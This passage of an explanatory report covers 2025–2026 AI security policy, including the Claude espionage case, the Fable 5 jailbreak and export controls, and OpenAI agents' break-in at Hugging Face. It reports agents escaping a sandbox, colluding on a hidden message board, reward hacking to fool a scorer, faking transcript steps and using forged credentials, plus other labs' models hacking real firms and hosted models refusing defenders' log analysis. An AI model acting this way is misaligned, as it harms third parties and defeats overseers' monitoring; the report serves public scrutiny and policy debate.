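Graham also defended chip controls by arguing that the hackers had used an American model because it was the best available, and that Anthropic could detect and stop them only because they had to go through its systems. This argument works at least as well against downloadable models, since nobody is watching when a spy agency runs one on its own computers. A legislator who accepted it could easily conclude that powerful models should stay closed.

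Defenders of open weights can also cite the incident. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the hackers at first, and Graham testified that the company took up to two weeks to detect them after the first confirmed offensive activity. Keeping a model closed therefore does not guarantee that it won't be misused, though the developer can cut off a user it catches.

LeCun's claim about motive is harder to test. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in September, before Sacks's attack, and SB 53 was already law when the report was published, so the report cannot have been intended to help pass it. The timing was still useful to Anthropic. Other AI companies were lobbying for a federal ban on state AI rules, and Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, responded to the disclosure by criticising them while explicitly excluding Anthropic from the criticism. A company can publish an accurate report partly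 because it helps its political position, and nothing in the public record shows how much that influenced Anthropic.

LeCun had an interest of his own as a Meta employee, although he was preparing to leave, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. That interest probably does not explain his view, because after leaving he also condemned American restrictions on foreigners' access to Anthropic's closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports.

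### What security researchers doubted

LeCun's word "dubious" had support among security researchers, who complained most often about missing evidence. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that attackers leave behind, so that others can check their own networks. Anthropic published none, and did not name the open-source hacking tools the group had used. A specialist who writes as djnn said that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable", and Kevin Beaumont, another well-known researcher, also objected to the missing indicators, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had included such details a month earlier in its report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

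Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. That would have helped the partners, but everyone else still has to rely on the company's account.

The attribution to China also rested on Anthropic's word. The researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Graham answered that Claude was better, and he gave some of the evidence for the attribution: the network the hackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. This evidence points to China, but working hours are easy to fake, and outsiders have not seen the technical evidence.

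Beaumont also said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Graham conceded this in December, testifying that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. But Anthropic had mainly claimed an advance in speed and scale. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team, which would matter a lot even if every technique were old.

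The sharpest dispute was over autonomy. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, could not believe that hackers got what they wanted from the model 90% of the time when ordinary users got refusals and nonsense. Other researchers said that AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and were not much more effective than hacking tools that had existed for decades. The critics had some reason to be wary of Anthropic's claims, because in 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, had boasted that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities, then backed down after a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both a bug and its fix.

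Later events have gone against the sceptics on what AI agents can do. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human professionals at finding weaknesses in a live network. The following July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These cases involved other systems, so they cannot confirm what Claude did in September 2025, but they make Anthropic's account much easier to believe. Murray took the most sensible view at the time in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, which argued that it would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay poor, whatever the truth about this campaign.

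### Hearings, letters and bills

The disclosure led directly to a House hearing. In a November 26 letter that cited Anthropic's report at length, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Amodei to testify on December 17. Graham appeared for the company. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* notes that the committee commended Anthropic for coming forward, while some security experts still wanted more technical detail.

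Members spent much of the hearing on China. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack "against our country", although Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, cited the campaign in criticizing President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. When Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure adequate safeguards in commercial AI products, Google's witness, Royal Hansen, described his company's security framework and an industry coalition.

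Most of the discussion of open-weight models came from Coates. He warned that American companies that built DeepSeek's model into their software were delegating decisions and trust to China, and cited CrowdStrike research that found the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. He proposed requiring software suppliers to disclose which AI models they used and where those models came from, which would still allow companies to use DeepSeek.

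Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, said it was "not about slowing innovation". He ended by proposing a working group of outside experts that would report to Congress. Trump had recently signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, so federal policy was moving away from what Murphy wanted.

The disclosure prompted Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, to write to the National Cyber Director. They asked when Anthropic had told the government about the attack, whether the hackers had targeted American agencies, and whether he knew of similar cases. They did not propose any rules for AI developers.

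The disclosure is harder to credit with any bill. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025) reported on a proposal for the National Security Agency to write a security framework for sensitive AI systems. Also in November, the House passed a bill by Ogles to coordinate the government's response to Chinese-linked hacking, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bills usually take longer than that to prepare, so work on both had probably begun before the announcement.

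In July 2026, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help American AI companies work together against espionage and other security threats, which more closely matched Graham's request for better threat sharing seven months earlier. But the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented the bill as a response to model theft and distillation as well as cyberattacks, and there had been other incidents by then. In September 2026, ten months after Murphy had asked for action "tomorrow", IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* still described the chance that Congress would pass AI safety legislation before the November election as remote.

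## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, with Congress still far from passing an AI safety law, the Trump administration became the first to limit the release of frontier models. Both were closed models made by Anthropic, the company Sacks had accused of frightening people into regulation. Anthropic had spent the previous two months warning about what its own technology could do.

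### The Mythos warning and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the computer. Outsiders could check more of these claims than of those in the November espionage report, because Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that maintainers had patched.

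Anthropic released Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. It gave the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic did not propose restricting open weights in this announcement or the original one, although a downloadable model is an obvious example of what worried it.

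Others thought the episode showed a need for binding rules. Just Security pointed out that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, and argued that regulators should be able to test a model and pause its release. It also cited reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to the model.

### The June 2 executive order

The administration was at first hostile to this kind of argument. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026, officials were discussing government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give the government early access to their models. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at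 Anthropic, attributes the administration's change to Mythos.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

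### The controls and their removal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. When it released the models, it said that Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of any previous model, and that the US government had helped test them.

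Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

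The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. An administration official said officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

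The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review asked whether a developer exports anything at all when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Commerce official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the government imposed the licence requirement, but the disclaimer applied only to the order's own section and so did not prevent it.

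The jailbreak looks like a weak reason for withdrawing a model. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

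On June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

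OpenAI had meanwhile faced a milder version of the same problem. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed to release the model first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

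### The August framework and open models

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

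Open models were left out partly because the framework depends on cooperation before release. Companies take part to stay on good terms with Washington, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". American developers of open models might well volunteer, however, so politics probably mattered more in leaving out their models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

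The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption also has drawbacks for open-weight developers. Fortune (2026) found that some companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and that some argued customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Restrictions on Chinese models remained a separate debate.

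### Did Anthropic bring the controls on itself?

One explanation for the June controls is that Anthropic persuaded the government to impose them by warning about AI. According to Digital Today, the Financial Times compared what Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2026 and found that Anthropic stressed AI's risks and the need for regulation far more. For Anthropic, the comparison covered official statements, social media posts and articles by the company and Amodei. It is good evidence that Anthropic warned more than OpenAI did, but it cannot show that officials acted because of those warnings. Anthropic also had more to warn about that spring, since it had just built a model that could break into most of the world's software.

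*They screwed us* (2026) reports that one official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released Fable knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, which most security experts also believe. The official was treating a candid warning as an admission of recklessness. A company that had not disclosed the limits of its safeguards would have been harder to criticize in this way.

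The other explanation is that officials were reacting to the model's capability. They could judge this for themselves because the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. An official told Axios in June that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Within two weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI had said much less about risk, so its own warnings are unlikely to explain the request, although Anthropic's may have made officials more nervous about every new model.

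OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a licence requirement, and capability does not explain the difference. The government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute played any part in the controls. Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off a telecoms company promptly when asked. The same Post report said that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

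The government therefore seems to have wanted a say over both companies' models mainly because of the capability, and to have treated Anthropic more harshly mainly because of distrust. Anthropic's warnings probably contributed by getting officials to take the capability seriously. The Straits Times reported that the administration's work on AI safety sped up after the April announcement.

### What the case means for the charge of regulatory capture

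If Anthropic's warnings were an attempt to win favourable regulation, the attempt went badly. Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three weeks, shortly after filing to go public. Two months later the government released a framework exempting open-weight models, although Amodei had called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks was now accusing Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

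Proponents of the capture theory can reply that a company might accept a bad month in return for years of favorable rules. Anthropic did keep asking for rules. On the night it shut off the models, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. Depending on how legislators wrote them, such rules could cover open-weight competitors that the August framework does not. Anthropic would also comply more easily than a small company, because it already has staff and computing power set aside for government testing. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate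 power in a few companies and agencies, whatever the companies intended.

This reply is possible, but the June events do little to support it. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also have kept asking for a fair legal process after an unfair one. And if both gains and losses count as signs of a long-term strategy, nothing that happened in June could have counted against the theory. The events are stronger evidence against the simpler claim that raising fears reliably benefits the company. Anthropic could not control what officials did with its warnings. It wanted a statute and got a letter with no details of the security concern.

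The controls may even have helped open-weight developers, the supposed victims in the theory. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote in August that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought customers were drawn to Chinese models more by low prices and the freedom to fine-tune downloaded weights, but agreed that the unpredictability made matters worse.

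## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, a month after the White House's request about GPT-5.6, a version of that model and an unreleased prototype broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of independent researchers each published an account, so outsiders could check far more of what happened than in Anthropic's espionage case.

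### Two companies investigate the same attack

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure over a weekend. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that let it run code on Hugging Face's machines, then used stolen credentials to move deeper into its systems. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models users download. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible, but thought it might be either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

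On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a software flaw and build a working attack on it. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and could install software only through an internal package store. They found an unknown flaw in the store's software and used it to escape the sandbox. OpenAI wrote that the models then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

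According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, AI agents, copies of the two models working through software tools, reached the internet on July 8. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used several accounts on other services and took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal says they did not compromise its platform.

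Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's July 21 statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is true only in a narrow sense. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents inside OpenAI's network. Staff stopped the test and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They linked the agents to the break-in on July 20, nine days after it began and twelve days after the agents had reached the internet.

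OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In May, during training, agents started leaving one another notes in the package store, and by May 26 some had used the store to get online. An OpenAI team noticed around then. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders shut the store down, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and let hacking tests resume on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

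An OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The employee also said that OpenAI closely monitored what agents did on its coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI said the models broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

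About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This seems more plausible than an attempt to steal answers, since the agents could already generate them.

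Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended. OpenAI found that during training the prototype had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody had planned, which taught it to do so more often. The company had also trained it to be persistent. The agents then faced tasks in ExploitGym that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

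The outside investigation concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and did not cover the earlier warnings, OpenAI's response to them or the accuracy of OpenAI's own report. Public information about the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. The company could also redact non-public information from the investigation's findings, although the researchers say they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge how hard the instructions pushed them.

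### Why both sides claimed the incident

Supporters of regulation saw a leading closed laboratory lose control of its own models and fail to notice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain one "of this capability level". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former auditor of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, said that a sandbox connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems. According to Booth, no law governed the security of models that AI companies run internally.

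Khlaaf's criticism is useful because it suggests a specific remedy. OpenAI could have contained its models better with methods that other industries already use, and a law could require developers to use them. Such a law would cover what developers do with a model before release, so it would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

Supporters of open weights cite Hugging Face's investigation, which involved analysing a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading closed models, but these refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Nvidia, which was assembling a coalition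 to build open-source security tools, argued that defenders who cannot run advanced AI themselves are at their weakest "at exactly the moment speed matters most", as Perrigo reports. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's announcement that AI safety would be "solved in the open".

Both companies profit from open models, but their account of the refusals is credible. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion than some of its allies. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. According to Hugging Face's notice, its existing monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, caught the attack, and the company used GLM-5.2 afterwards to analyse it. Perrigo exaggerates when he writes that Hugging Face could detect the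 intrusion only by using a Chinese model.

Closed developers can fix part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. But a company that has not enrolled before an emergency may not get access in time, and one that uses a hosted model still has to send sensitive data to somebody else. Open weights give defenders an advantage here, although the incident does not show whether it outweighs the advantage to attackers.

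Open-weight models would also help attackers, because anyone who downloads one can weaken its refusals, as OpenAI deliberately did with its own models for the test. OpenAI predicted in its August report that hostile groups will copy how the agents worked together. For now, few could match the resources behind this attack, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them far larger computing allowances than it sells to customers. A well-funded group with a downloadable model as capable as the prototype would be a serious threat, but no such group or model took part in this attack.

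### The first demands

On July 22, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for "mandatory independent safety testing and oversight", mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, 2026). The demand for disclosure suits this incident better than the demand for testing. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to test would not have prevented the attack unless it came with standards for testing safely.

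Some Republicans also wanted the government to do more. Representative Jay Obernolte of California said the attack showed the need for a properly funded federal body to assess frontier models (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). A White House official agreed that the existing team could use more resources but said hiring was difficult. In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), Public Citizen asked for an investigation and legally binding standards. Members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier AI that month, and technology companies signed a letter urging the government not to ban open weights.

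On August 10, Casar and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs of the incident. He also sent Anthropic a similar letter about its own incidents. Both companies replied without releasing their logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he called both answers "insufficient" and objected to the limited scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He also said Anthropic had not disclosed how many times in the past year a model running inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel either company to answer.

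The demand that attracted most attention came in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28 and signed by employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees had signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

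The letter's signatories worried that AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter, as reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The attack on Hugging Face made the signatories' worry more vivid, although their argument does not depend on it. Their request does not mention open weights, but any workable system for pacing the whole frontier would have to cover open-weight developers once they got close to it, or those developers would catch up and pass everyone else.

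Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. On September 4, in a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

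### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

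A wider search then found a fourth case. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9, about eight months later.

In these four cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's models had, and whoever set up the tests is partly to blame. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and gave METR access to transcripts and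 staff for an independent investigation.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Within two months of OpenAI's statement, four of the largest American developers had acknowledged such incidents, all involving closed models.

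The sequence is evidence both for and against relying on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for problems and publish what it found, without any legal order. But Anthropic had not noticed the January break-in until that search, which it began because of a scandal at a competitor. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them.

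### Did California law require a report?

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines four categories of reportable "critical safety incident". Even assuming OpenAI's models exceeded the law's computing threshold, three of the four clearly do not fit the attack.

| Category in SB 53 | The attack on Hugging Face |
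|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right type of event, but the harm fell far short of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
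| Deception of the developer by a model to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends on the deception category, which applies only if every part of it is met. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. They could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

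The August findings mostly settle that point. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained steps that agents had successfully faked, though only on a small scale. The agents had also used forged credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls, which most people would call deceptive. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It could also point out that both reports found the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and hardly ever a person. But the law does not require the deception to succeed against a human, and a scorer that checks for cheating could reasonably count as monitoring.

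SB 53's exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against assigned targets, and had not asked the agents to deceive it or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena also thought this part of the definition was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

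OpenAI's best defence is the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A regulator could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. It could also quote OpenAI's report, which calls the abilities the models showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". This is good evidence of increased risk from the hacking but weaker evidence of increased risk from the deception, since faking steps in a test transcript falls far short of causing a billion dollars in damage.

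OpenAI could therefore reasonably have decided in July that it had no duty to report. The August findings strengthen the argument for a duty, but probably not enough to be confident that a court would accept it.

The public would have learned very little from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI published more than that the day after it connected the attack to its models, and eventually released a 37-page report. But it had little choice about the first announcement, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system in their evidence.

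Other versions of the law would have covered the incident more easily. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it also counted near misses. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said that the bill his legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that after lobbying by OpenAI and others, the final version "allows companies to hide events like this". The final version was not yet in force. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office, and warns that the European duty to report also has important gaps.

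In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. If the state responds by requiring reports of near misses, OpenAI will lose little because it has already published its worst one. It will learn more about its competitors only if the state makes the reports public.

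## The federal bills of 2026 and what they say about open weights

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest providers to be able to shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set federal rules for frontier developers and override much of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Neither bill would ban open-weight models, and both would put most of their duties on companies that sell closed models. But each would give officials a power they could use to stop some open-weight releases.

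### The AI Kill Switch Act

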